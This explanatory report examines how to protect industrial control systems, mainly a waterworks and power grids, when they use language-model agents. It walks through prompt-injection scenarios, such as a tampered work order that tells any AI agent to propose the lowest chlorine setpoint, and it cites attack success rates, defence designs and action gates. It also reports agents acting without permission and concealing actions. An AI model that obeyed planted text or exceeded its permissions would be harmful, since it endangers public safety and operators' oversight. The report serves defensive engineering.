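| OT pushes data out | Use of a standing connection into OT | False readings in the exported data |
| One-way transfer | Commands returning over that link | Bad advice, and other links such as a supplier's remote access |
| Buffer zone | Direct traffic between office and OT | Tampering with the copy in the zone |
| Separate agent identity | Borrowed permissions and ambiguous logs | Misuse of the permissions the agent has |
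| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Later or wider use of a stolen credential | An injection while the credential is valid |

A one-way export link cannot carry an approved setpoint back, so the operator reads the proposal on an office screen and types the value into SCADA. This takes longer and allows typing errors, but the operator has the live readings in view when entering the value. A button that sends the value directly would need a return path, and the utility would lose the protection of a one-way link. If the utility accepts that loss, the return path should carry only setpoint proposals, and separate software should check each one.

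No network arrangement protects the operator from being misled. A false statement in the contractor's note about the new sensor could lead the agent to recommend the wrong setpoint, and the operator may type it in. No firewall would block that command, because it comes from an authorised person at an authorised console.

### How much human approval catches

The largest measurement comes from software development. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who supervised a coding agent. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

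Anthropic published this to justify replacing routine approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Yan's participants did much better than the testers, blocking 59.6% of the excessive actions when they had to approve every step, but they faced only 18 requests, written in plain language.

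Expertise helps people resist wrong AI advice, though how much is uncertain. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the most experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of the least experienced fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), by contrast, medical experts abandoned a correct estimate to follow wrong advice in only 38 of 560 assessments. The two results are not directly comparable, because the 560 include cases where the advice was right. The experts in the second study also made their own estimates first, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that deciding before seeing a recommendation reduces over-reliance.

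Plant operators may show less automation bias than paid test participants. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. Much of the strong evidence for the bias came from online workers with no stake in the task, while studies of experts doing their own kind of work found a weaker effect or none. None of these experiments tested operators approving setpoints proposed by a language model.

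The operator's workload may matter more than expertise. If each of the agent's 288 daily checks produced a proposal, an operator who spent eight seconds on each, about the pace in Yan's study, would need 38 minutes a day. Properly checking the chlorine trend, a second measurement and the relevant work order might take three minutes per proposal, or more than 14 hours a day. If the agent proposed only substantial changes, perhaps four times a day, the same checks would take 12 minutes a day.

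People also seem to pay more attention when they are asked to make fewer, larger decisions. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Some plans are probably just unsuitable, so closer attention may not explain the whole difference. Written criteria would help as well, because two careful operators may decide differently on the same proposal. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who judged which of 125 agent actions were risky reached an agreement score of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

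### What the approver needs to see

An approver who sees only the agent's own summary has nothing independent to check it against, and would miss the kind of concealed action that Dziemian and colleagues counted in their competition. Approval requests can also be uninformative when the agent conceals nothing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the approval request showed a command without its effect, and in 80 the user had switched approvals off or let them pass automatically.

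More explanation is not a reliable cure. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on correct and incorrect answers alike, whereas citations of sources were associated with less misplaced reliance. *Trusting the Tool* adds that explanations help when checking an answer is easy compared with working it out. For a chlorine proposal, software other than the agent should therefore display:

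- the present setpoint, the proposed one and the permitted range;
- the chlorine trend straight from SCADA, with a recent hand-tested sample;
- the passage the agent relied on, with its author and date;
- the expected effect, and what would happen if the operator declined;
- how to reverse the change, and when the proposal expires.

In the contractor's case, the third item would show that the recommendation depends entirely on one sentence in a work order, and the hand-tested sample would show whether that sentence is true. The operator could also write down a preferred setpoint before opening the proposal, and should be free to edit the proposal as well as accept or reject it.

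*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, rotating people between tasks, and choosing approvers who have the expertise to judge a proposal and nothing to gain from accepting it. The manager who bought the agent, for example, would be a poor choice. At the waterworks, operators type the value into SCADA themselves, so planted errors belong in training exercises, where they can't reach the real pump.

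### The cost in speed and usefulness

A three-minute check does little harm at a waterworks if the chlorine in its tank changes over hours. The same delay could do much more harm in a power grid, where an overloaded line may need relief before anyone has read a proposal. Conventional protection has to handle such cases, so the agent is left with slower work. In software development, Anthropic reports that business users of the automated check complete about 25% more code changes than others, though the teams that adopted it may have been more productive anyway.

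AI advice can help operators even when they make every decision themselves. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested a recommendation system with 47 people in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The results indicated that people who had the system's support felt their workload was lower and understood the situation better. The system used other kinds of AI, so a language model might not bring the same benefit.

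The permissions can change over time. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends expanding an agent's access in stages, withdrawing it after failures, and putting reversibility ahead of efficiency. At the waterworks, the approval record would help guide these changes. If operators have accepted every proposal for six months, they may have stopped checking, which a training exercise with planted errors could reveal. Or the decision may be so regular that an engineer can replace the language model with an ordinary rule in the PLC.

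## Making the agent harder to steer

The waterworks' permission table prevents injected text from controlling the pump, but the agent can still propose any chlorine setpoint within the engineers' range. Suppose the range is 0.6 to 1.2 milligrams per litre and the current setpoint is 0.8. Someone has tampered with the work order about the new sensor, adding an instruction that any AI agent reading it should propose the lowest permitted setpoint. An operator then asks the agent why chlorine use has risen.

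The utility can choose a model trained to disregard such instructions, run software that scans for them, or design the agent so that nothing in a work order can determine its next action. Training and scanning make a successful attack less likely. A suitable design can rule out some attacks, but it limits what the agent can do.

### Training models to rank instructions

Large developers train their models to weigh an instruction by its source. Instructions from the company that built the agent take priority over the operator's, and text that arrives through a tool has no authority of its own. When the agent fetches the tampered work order, its software labels the text as a tool result. If the training has worked, the model takes the date of the sensor replacement from the text, ignores the added instruction and answers the operator's question.

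OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that writes injections for them to resist while they complete ordinary tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override higher-ranking instructions and 99.79% of indirect attacks, compared with 96.23% of indirect attacks for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of indirect attacks that succeeded therefore fell from about one in 27 to one in 480.

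Those attacks came from the same kind of automated attacker that OpenAI uses in training, so the scores partly reflect practice against similar attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that such percentages count successful attempts in test environments and do not measure the probability of a breach in real use.

Ranking instructions is hard in a plant because work orders are supposed to contain instructions. If the operator asks the agent to prepare whatever a contractor's work order requires, the model has to decide which of the instructions in it the operator meant to authorise. Ranking also does not protect against a false statement, such as a claim that the new sensor reads 20% low, because the statement contains no instruction for the model to disregard.

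A utility cannot retrain a closed model, but its own software can mark outside text more clearly. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method, Spotlighting, on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and found that attacks succeeded slightly more often with it than without it. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so the result may not hold for current models, but it is still a reason to test the marking before relying on it.

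### Detecting suspicious text

A detector is a separate program, often a small model trained on examples of injections. When the agent fetches the tampered work order, the detector reads it before the agent does. If the detector flags the added instruction, the software can cut out that passage, withhold the whole document or stop the job.

Another detector can check the model's output by comparing each proposed tool call with the operator's request. Here the operator asked for an explanation, so a call that proposes the lowest permitted setpoint should look out of place even if the work order seemed harmless.

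Anthropic combines the two in its coding agent. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that one layer inspects tool results before the model acts on them and another blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attacker has to get past both. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that such safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser from 31.5% to 0.5%.

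Detectors still miss attacks. David C warns against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Using a language model as the detector makes attacks harder but does not guarantee protection. As Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, the attacker then has to deceive two models.

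Detectors also raise false alarms. In tests by Wen and colleagues, the agent completed about a third fewer ordinary office tasks with either of two detectors. The loss could easily be greater in a plant, because pump manuals are full of commands to close valves and switch things off, which a detector could mistake for injected instructions. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of documents and the agent read 300 a day, staff would get three false alarms a day and might go for months without a real one. They would probably stop reading the alarms carefully.

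A flagged work order should therefore go to someone who can check it with the contractor, and the agent should tell the operator that its answer leaves the work order out. David C also suggests watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries before an injection works.

### What the 2026 tests measured

Anthropic and OpenAI both report results from a test that the security company Gray Swan developed with government institutes and model developers. The version in Anthropic's September 2026 system card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan took the attacks from public competitions and chose ones that had worked on several models. The attacks are meant to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as deleting data or sending money. The table shows how likely an attacker was to succeed at least once in 15 attempts.

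| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

The OpenAI figures come from OpenAI's own card, which used a slightly different set of 1,810 attacks, and the models ran with different safeguards. Small gaps between companies therefore mean little. Most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison scored between 24% and 53%.

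With a single attempt, the rate for Fable 5.1 was 0.1%. Within 15 attempts, attacks on it succeeded 4.1% of the time when it operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, 0.3% when it was coding and 0.0% when it called tools. The waterworks agent calls tools, so it belongs in the group with the lowest rate. Still, a contractor who files two work orders a week would have 15 attempts in under two months.

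The Fable score includes answers from an older model, Opus 4.8, which answered instead in the 23% of runs where Anthropic's filters for dangerous cyber or biology content stopped Fable 5.1 from answering. The success rate was about the same whether or not this happened.

Scores also depend on the version of the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Opus 5's launch figure, a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts. By September, Anthropic was reporting results from a version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, on which the same model scored 4.8%.

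Attackers who adapt to a defence do much better than fixed tests suggest. Anthropic therefore also reports a test with an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios. The attacker then made 200 attempts per scenario against newer Claude models. The results below are for models that reasoned before answering.

| Model | Successful attempts, no detectors | Scenarios broken, no detectors | Successful attempts, with detectors | Scenarios broken, with detectors |
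|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on the fixed attacks but worse here. The cheaper Sonnet 5 did best of the three. Anthropic notes that few real attackers could train on a copy of the exact situation they plan to attack. Hundreds of failed attempts might also give them away. For a plant, the number of scenarios broken may be more useful than the percentage of attempts that succeed, because one success could be enough to cause harm.

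Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection in a year. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported in late 2025 that attackers succeeded against the model 33.6% of the time within ten attempts, on an earlier Gray Swan test. In September 2026, the equivalent rate for Opus 5 was 3.6%. The attacks were different, but the drop is too large to come only from a change of test.

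Resistance to prompt injection has not improved steadily. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, describes an analysis in which the research group CAISS found that Claude Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. CAISS complained that Anthropic had given this little prominence in its system card, beneath a reassuring headline, and found similar setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

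A low attack success rate in one kind of task may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. A supplier that quotes a single percentage to the waterworks should also be able to name the kind of task, the number of attempts and the safeguards used in the test.

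### Planning before reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues take a different approach and assume that the injection will fool whichever model reads it. Their designs follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six patterns that apply this principle with varying strictness.

In the strictest pattern, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results. Another pattern gives each document to a separate copy of the model that may return only a very limited answer. At the waterworks, a different copy would read each work order and answer yes or no on whether it records a sensor replacement. The tampered work order could cause a wrong answer about itself, but it could not affect how the other copies read their work orders.

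In a third pattern, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind by Debenedetti and colleagues, develops this idea into a complete system with two language models, one for planning and one for reading. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works. For the operator's question, the steps would be as follows.

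1. The planning model receives the question and the descriptions of the tools, but no plant documents.
2. It writes a short program: fetch a week of dosing readings, fetch the work orders for the dosing equipment, find out whether anyone replaced a sensor and how far the new one is off, then explain the rise and, if necessary, propose a corrected setpoint.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. When it reaches the tampered work order, it passes the text to the reading model, which has no tools.
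4. The reading model returns the details the program asked for. The software stores them with tags that record where each value came from and who may see it. The planning model never reads them.
5. Before every tool call, the software applies the utility's policies to the call, its values and their tags, and either allows or refuses it.

The added instruction can completely mislead the reading model without gaining control of a tool. The program already exists, so the instruction cannot add a setpoint proposal to a plan that had none, skip a step or send the readings somewhere new. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control flow integrity, which means that only the planner decides which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions.

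The guarantee doesn't depend on how well either model resists injections, but it has conditions. The operator's question must be trustworthy. If the operator pasted the contractor's note into it, the note would reach the planner. The software that runs the program must be free of serious flaws. Any tool result that the system treats as trusted must be trustworthy, and the policies must cover the right cases.

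#### What the agent loses

Planning first makes an agent less adaptable. If the work orders mention a bad batch of chlorine, an ordinary agent can go on to search the delivery records. An agent using CaMeL can do so only if its plan already allowed for that step. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks like this, where the agent has to act on what it finds, and found none that was secure, useful and fast at once. Some took up to three times as long as an undefended agent or used up to three times as many tokens, and some refused so early that the agent was useless for complex work.

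Wen and colleagues propose a compromise called AgentSys. Before the main agent calls a tool, it declares which details it will accept, such as the date of the replacement and the size of the sensor's error. A temporary worker agent reads the work order and returns only those details, so the main agent never sees the rest. If the worker tries to use a tool that changes something, another model compares the call with the operator's request. If that model rejects the call, the system removes anything in the work order that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again.

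The main agent can still decide its next step from what it has learned, so it could go on to the delivery records. The added instruction also does not stay in the main agent's context. In an ordinary agent, text from the first tool call influences every later decision. Wen and colleagues found that in tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when they arrived with the first result and 5.9% when they arrived with the third.

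They compared AgentSys with other defences on AgentDojo, a test with 97 office tasks and 629 attack cases, using GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 30.7% |
| Spotlighting | 59.9% | 35.2% |
| ProtectAI detector | 40.6% | 6.8% |
| PIGuard detector | 43.3% | 0.9% |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 0.8% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. The test used a small 2024 model, which is probably a poor planner, so the loss may be smaller with a current one. When Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, stronger planners helped, but the system still kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for CaMeL on AgentDojo,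 because they had to cover every screen the agent might encounter.

AgentSys appears to lose nothing, but its designers ran the comparison, and its protection makes attacks less likely to succeed without ruling them out. A text field can still carry an instruction back to the main agent, and the software checks only that the worker's reply is in a valid data format, not that it contains only the details requested. When the attacker adapted to the design, the attack success rate rose to 2.1% overall and 6.9% in the banking tasks. A waterworks that built something similar could be stricter and accept only a date and a number within set limits from a work order.

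Both designs also use more tokens because they split the work among several models. In the same tests, AgentSys used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and CaMeL used more than seven times as many. If those ratios applied to the waterworks' 288 daily decisions, the estimated annual cost of Claude Opus 5.5 would rise from $7,569 to roughly $30,000 with AgentSys and $56,000 with CaMeL. Calling the agent only when a reading is unusual would save far more than choosing AgentSys over CaMeL.

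### Whether the flaw can be removed

David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that training and marking can ever fully teach a model to separate instructions from data. SQL injection has a complete fix, but attacks still peaked around 2010, years after people first described it in the 1990s, and it took many breaches before safer defaults made them rare. He fears a similar wave of attacks as companies build language models into most of their software, this time without a complete fix to end it.

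He therefore advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and says a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

The Decoder reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's own software. Results like this support the more hopeful view of the models and may well be good enough for an office assistant, but they cannot show that the flaw is gone. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, zero failures would be statistically compatible with a weakness in about one situation in 43, and attackers choose the situations that suit them.

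Beurer-Kellner and colleagues share David C's doubts about fixing the model. They note that researchers have tried for more than a decade to make image-recognition systems resist deliberately misleading pictures, without solving the problem. But they believe a system can be secure even when its model is vulnerable, as long as its builders give up on an agent that can do anything. David C recommends their paper and also favours using ordinary software to limit what the model can do, so they agree on most of the practical steps. The open question is how much useful work an agent can do under such limits.

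The waterworks is a favourable case because its agent has few tools and operators tend to ask the same kinds of question, so a planner can prepare for most of them. An assistant that reads email from anyone and can use every program on an engineer's laptop would lose much more functionality.

David C also cites a rule, from an online discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have only a person's privileges while it processes text from that person. Under this rule, an agent that had read the contractor's note could record the repair as finished, because the contractor is allowed to do that, but it could no longer propose a setpoint. The operator would still get an explanation for the higher chlorine use but would have to work out the correction.

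### A wrong value in a permitted action

Even when planning is separated from reading, false data can still change the agent's output, which matters a great deal in a plant. Suppose the work order contains no instructions, only the false statement that the new sensor reads 20% low. The operator has asked for a corrected setpoint, so the plan includes proposing one. The reading model returns the 20% figure, as the program requested. The program then calculates that the sensor should show 0.64 milligrams per litre when the water contains 0.8, and proposes 0.64 as the new setpoint.

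That value is within the permitted range, and every tool call is in the plan. But the sensor was accurate, so if the operator accepts the proposal, the town's water will get 20% less chlorine than intended. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the same weakness in an office assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. Text hidden in the calendar can change what the email says, though not who receives it.

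False information can also determine which of its planned actions an agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their tests, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent followed the branch of its plan for handling such notices and clicked on it. A waterworks agent might plan to correct the setpoint only if someone has replaced the sensor. If it relies on the work order to check this, whoever writes the order decides whether the setpoint changes.

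CaMeL's tags can close part of this gap. Nikolaou and colleagues treat any value calculated from untrusted data as untrusted too, so the 0.64 would stay linked to the contractor's text even after the program combined it with a reading from the historian. A policy could then block every setpoint proposal that depends on a work order, but the agent could no longer use a contractor's correction even when it was true.

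The waterworks could instead treat the work order only as a reason to check the sensor. The agent would report that the contractor believes the sensor reads low, the operator would test a water sample by hand and enter the result, and the program would calculate the setpoint from that result. CaMeL itself checks each call only when it is about to run. The extension by Nikolaou and colleagues checks the whole plan before it starts, so it could reject any plan in which the setpoint might be proposed before the hand test. It simplifies loops in the program to do this, so it may also reject some safe plans. In the contractor's case, the sample would show that the sensor was accurate, and the setpoint would stay at 0.8.

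## Checking each proposed action against a model of the plant

An action gate is software outside the agent that approves or rejects each proposed action before it reaches equipment. It checks only what the action would do to the plant, so it should reject a bad command whether an injection or the model's own mistake caused it.

### From proposal to release

One example of a gate is TwinGridShield, a power-grid prototype that Rafy described in August 2026. The agent cannot send free text to the control system and must instead fill in a typed command, a form with a fixed list of actions and fields. The prototype accepts four actions: change a generator's output, open (disconnect) a line, cut off part of the demand at one location, or do nothing. Software first checks that the form is complete, that the equipment exists and that the numbers are in range.

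A correctly completed form can still be dangerous. In Rafy's example, a tampered work order tells the agent to open a heavily loaded line in order to clear a diagnostic code. The line exists and the command is valid, but the power has to flow somewhere else and may overload another line. The gate therefore applies the command to a twin first. A twin is a computer model of the plant or grid that predicts what an action would do. The gate releases the command only if the predicted state meets every limit its engineers have encoded:

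G(x, a) = 1 if a is well formed and f(x, a) ∈ S; otherwise G(x, a) = 0

Here x is the estimated present state of the grid, a is the proposed action and f is the twin, so f(x, a) is the state the twin predicts. S is the set of acceptable states, in which the network remains connected, every line carries no more than its rating, every generator runs between its minimum and maximum, and the demand cut off stays within fixed limits. If G is 1, the command goes out. If G is 0, the gate withholds the command, lists the limits the action would have broken and passes the case to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

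Rafy proves that no released command takes the grid outside S, on three assumptions:

- every command passes through the gate;
- the equipment executes only commands the gate has released;
- the twin correctly predicts every quantity that the limits refer to.

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) tested a control layer on a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid. The layer ran only approved tools and held any action with side effects until an operator agreed. These rules held in all 1,416 runs, across four language models. Without the layer, one of the four models acted without permission in all 45 runs that required it.

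At the waterworks, an operator who types the agent's setpoint into SCADA bypasses any check on the office network. A check there can screen what the operator sees, but to satisfy the first assumption, the utility would have to put the check between SCADA and the PLC, or in the PLC itself.

The gate also needs the state of the plant, because the same command can be safe at one moment and dangerous at the next. For example, setting a machine to 100 revolutions per minute may be fine when its light curtain, a beam that detects someone reaching in, is clear, but could injure someone when the beam is blocked. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, tested four open-weight models on 15 such pairs of cases. Without the machine's state, none could reliably distinguish the two cases, even with the safety rules. With the state, the models got between 0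 and 13 pairs right. An ordinary program got all 15, though it used the same rules that defined the right answers. The models were small, and a stronger one would probably do better, but if a plant's operators can write its rules down, they have little reason to let a language model apply them.

### A thousand simulated proposals

Rafy tested the gate on a standard 14-bus grid with five generators and 20 lines. A bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect. The standard case has no suitable line ratings, so Rafy set each one at 135% of the line's normal flow, or 25 megawatts (MW) if that was higher. Rafy ran 1,000 trials, each with varied demand and a single proposed action.

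A programmed random source, not a language model, proposed the actions. Rafy set it to choose an unsafe action 84% of the time in the 500 trials that represented an attack and 6% of the time in the other 500. It produced 421 unsafe actions in the attack trials. Rafy then ran the same proposals through four kinds of check.

| Check before execution | Unsafe actions released in 500 attack trials |
|---|---|
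| None | 421 |
| Format of the command | 421 |
| Text filter | 210 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 |

The format check stopped nothing because every unsafe proposal was a valid command. The text filter caught only injections with visible markers. TwinGridShield also stopped 40 unsafe proposals in the ordinary trials and blocked no safe ones. Of its 461 rejections, 330 were for overloaded lines, 66 for splitting the network and 65 for cutting off too much demand. A check typically took less than 0.2 milliseconds.

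The figure of 421 doesn't measure how often an injection would sway a real agent, since it follows from the 84% setting. Any correctly programmed gate would have scored zero, because the gate judged each action with the same grid model that had labelled it safe or unsafe. As Rafy acknowledges, the result confirms that the software follows its own rule. Whether the rule protects a real grid depends on the third assumption.

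### When the twin is wrong

Rafy next made the true grid differ from the gate's model, and left out trials in which the grid was already unsafe. The table shows the unsafe-approval rate, the share of truly unsafe requests that the gate approved.

| Size of error | Demand at each bus wrong by up to this much | True line ratings below recorded ones by this much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
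| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Suppose the agent proposes opening a line, and the twin predicts that a neighbouring line will then carry 90 MW. The neighbouring line's recorded limit is 100 MW, so the gate releases the command. If the true limit is 80 MW, the line now carries 12.5% more than it safely can. The check failed because the recorded limit was wrong, even though the twin calculated the flow correctly and the gate applied its rule correctly.

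Errors in demand did less damage because they were random. Demand may be higher than measured at one bus and lower at another, so the effects on a line partly cancel. In the other test, every line was weaker than recorded, so the errors did not cancel.

An error of 20% on every line at once is a stress test, but inaccurate ratings are a known problem. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, warned utilities in *Consideration of Actual Field Conditions in Determination of Facility Ratings* (2010) that differences between the design of their lines and conditions in the field might be "both significant and widespread". *Managing Transmission Line Ratings* (2022), a rule from the US energy regulator FERC, explains that hot weather lowers a line's true rating and that many recorded ratings rested on weather assumptions nobody regularly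 adjusted. FERC issued the rule to change this, so the records may be better now.

A safety margin would help, because a gate that counted only 80% of each recorded rating would reject the 90 MW flow. But it would also reject that flow on a cool day, when the line can safely carry 100 MW. Rafy's gate had no such margin, and its false-rejection rate, the share of safe requests it blocked, stayed at zero. The study therefore doesn't show how much a margin would raise that rate.

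The twin can also leave things out. Rafy's twin uses DC power flow, a simplified calculation that covers the flow of active power but not voltages. According to *Enhanced Energy Management System with Corrective Transmission Switching Strategy. Part I* (2018), operators who plan generation with the simplified model afterwards run the full calculation and check what would happen if particular components failed. Outside the power sector, a plant may have no suitable twin at all. The dissertation *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that many industrial sites lack the digital models its method relies on.

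### Older monitors and shields

Engineers were checking commands this way before anyone connected a language model to a grid. *Runtime Semantic Security Analysis to Detect and Mitigate Control-Related Attacks* (Lin, Slagell and colleagues, 2016) describes a monitor that reads commands on the SCADA network and calculates their effect on power flows. It was built to detect harmful commands that intruders send in a valid format. On a grid model with 2,736 buses, its analysis took 200 milliseconds, with about 0.78% false positives and 0.01% false negatives. Speed therefore seems unlikely to be the main obstacle to a gate that checks an agent's commands on a large grid.

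Aircraft also have a version of this check. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out in a tight turn and the F-16 went into a dive. An automatic system, which had not intervened until then, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Simplex architecture, from the 1990s, applies the same idea to control software. An advanced controller runs the plant, a simpler one stands by, and a decision module switches to the simpler one when necessary. Traditionally, engineers certify the decision module and the backup controller in advance, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and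 colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace the advance proof that the backup is safe.

Safety shields come from research on software that learns by trial and error. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield in advance from written safety rules and a simplified model of the software's surroundings. The shield either gives the software a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe action it chooses.

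A shield checks further ahead than TwinGridShield does. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It is still within its limits because it hasn't hit anything, but no driver could stop it in time. A gate that checks only the next state could approve the command that put the car there.

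These older systems also tend to have a safe fallback. The F-16 pulls up, and Simplex switches to its backup controller. By contrast, when TwinGridShield rejects a command, it leaves the grid as it is and requests help, which is adequate only if the grid can safely stay in that state until help arrives. The older methods also need an accurate model. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model becomes invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model.

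### Recovering from a state that is already unsafe

Suppose two lines are overloaded and relieving them takes two actions. After the first action, one line would still be overloaded, so the predicted state is outside S. A strict gate therefore rejects that action, and the agent can never start relieving the overloads.

*SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the language model Qwen3-14B on a small simulated grid. The agent recovered the grid in none of 21 attempts with a strict gate, and in one with no gate. It recovered the grid in all 21 with the paper's own gate, which allows an action that leaves some lines overloaded, provided that it overloads no new line and makes no existing overload noticeably worse.

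Adding the overloads into a single score worked much less well, with at most nine recoveries. If two lines are each 10 units over their limits, an action might change the overloads to 19 and 0.1 units. The total falls from 20 to 19.1, so a gate that checks only the total would approve the action, even though one line's overload has nearly doubled.

In another 60 runs, Zhou and colleagues gave the agent injected instructions or false observations, and the gate kept the grid from getting worse in every run. The results show that a gate's rule can matter as much as its strictness. However, the twin matched the simulated grid exactly, as in Rafy's main test, so the results don't show how well the better rule works with a faulty model.

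Blocking unsafe actions also doesn't ensure that an agent completes its task. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that even when enforcement stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings.

### Where a gate is hard to build

Slow processes make it hard to decide how far ahead the twin should simulate. Suppose the waterworks wants at least 0.25 milligrams of chlorine per litre at the farthest tap, and water in the pipes loses half its chlorine every 24 hours. The agent proposes a setpoint of 0.64. On an ordinary day, water reaches that tap in 24 hours with 0.32 left. On a quiet holiday weekend, it takes 36 hours and arrives with 0.23, below the minimum. A twin that simulated only one hour ahead would approve the setpoint on both days, as would a check that allowed any setpoint from 0.6 to 1.2.

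Engineers must therefore choose the period based on how the process behaves. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating the actions that industrial language models recommend, fixes the period in the description of the plant so that the system under test cannot shorten it to hide a delayed effect. But a longer prediction gives errors more time to grow. Chlorine disappears faster in warm water, so a twin that engineers adjusted in March may overestimate how much chlorine remains in August.

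The plant can also change between the check and the action. D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe an agent that proposes restarting a conveyor just before an operator pauses it to clear a jam. The gate may have approved the restart using a copy of the state from before the pause. In their tests, checking a copy always left a gap of a few milliseconds to more than 100, and only a check inside the controller closed it. They also attached a version number to each command so that the controller refused any command based on a state that had since changed. At the waterworks, an operator may take three minutes to approve a setpoint, so the PLC should make the final check when the value arrives.

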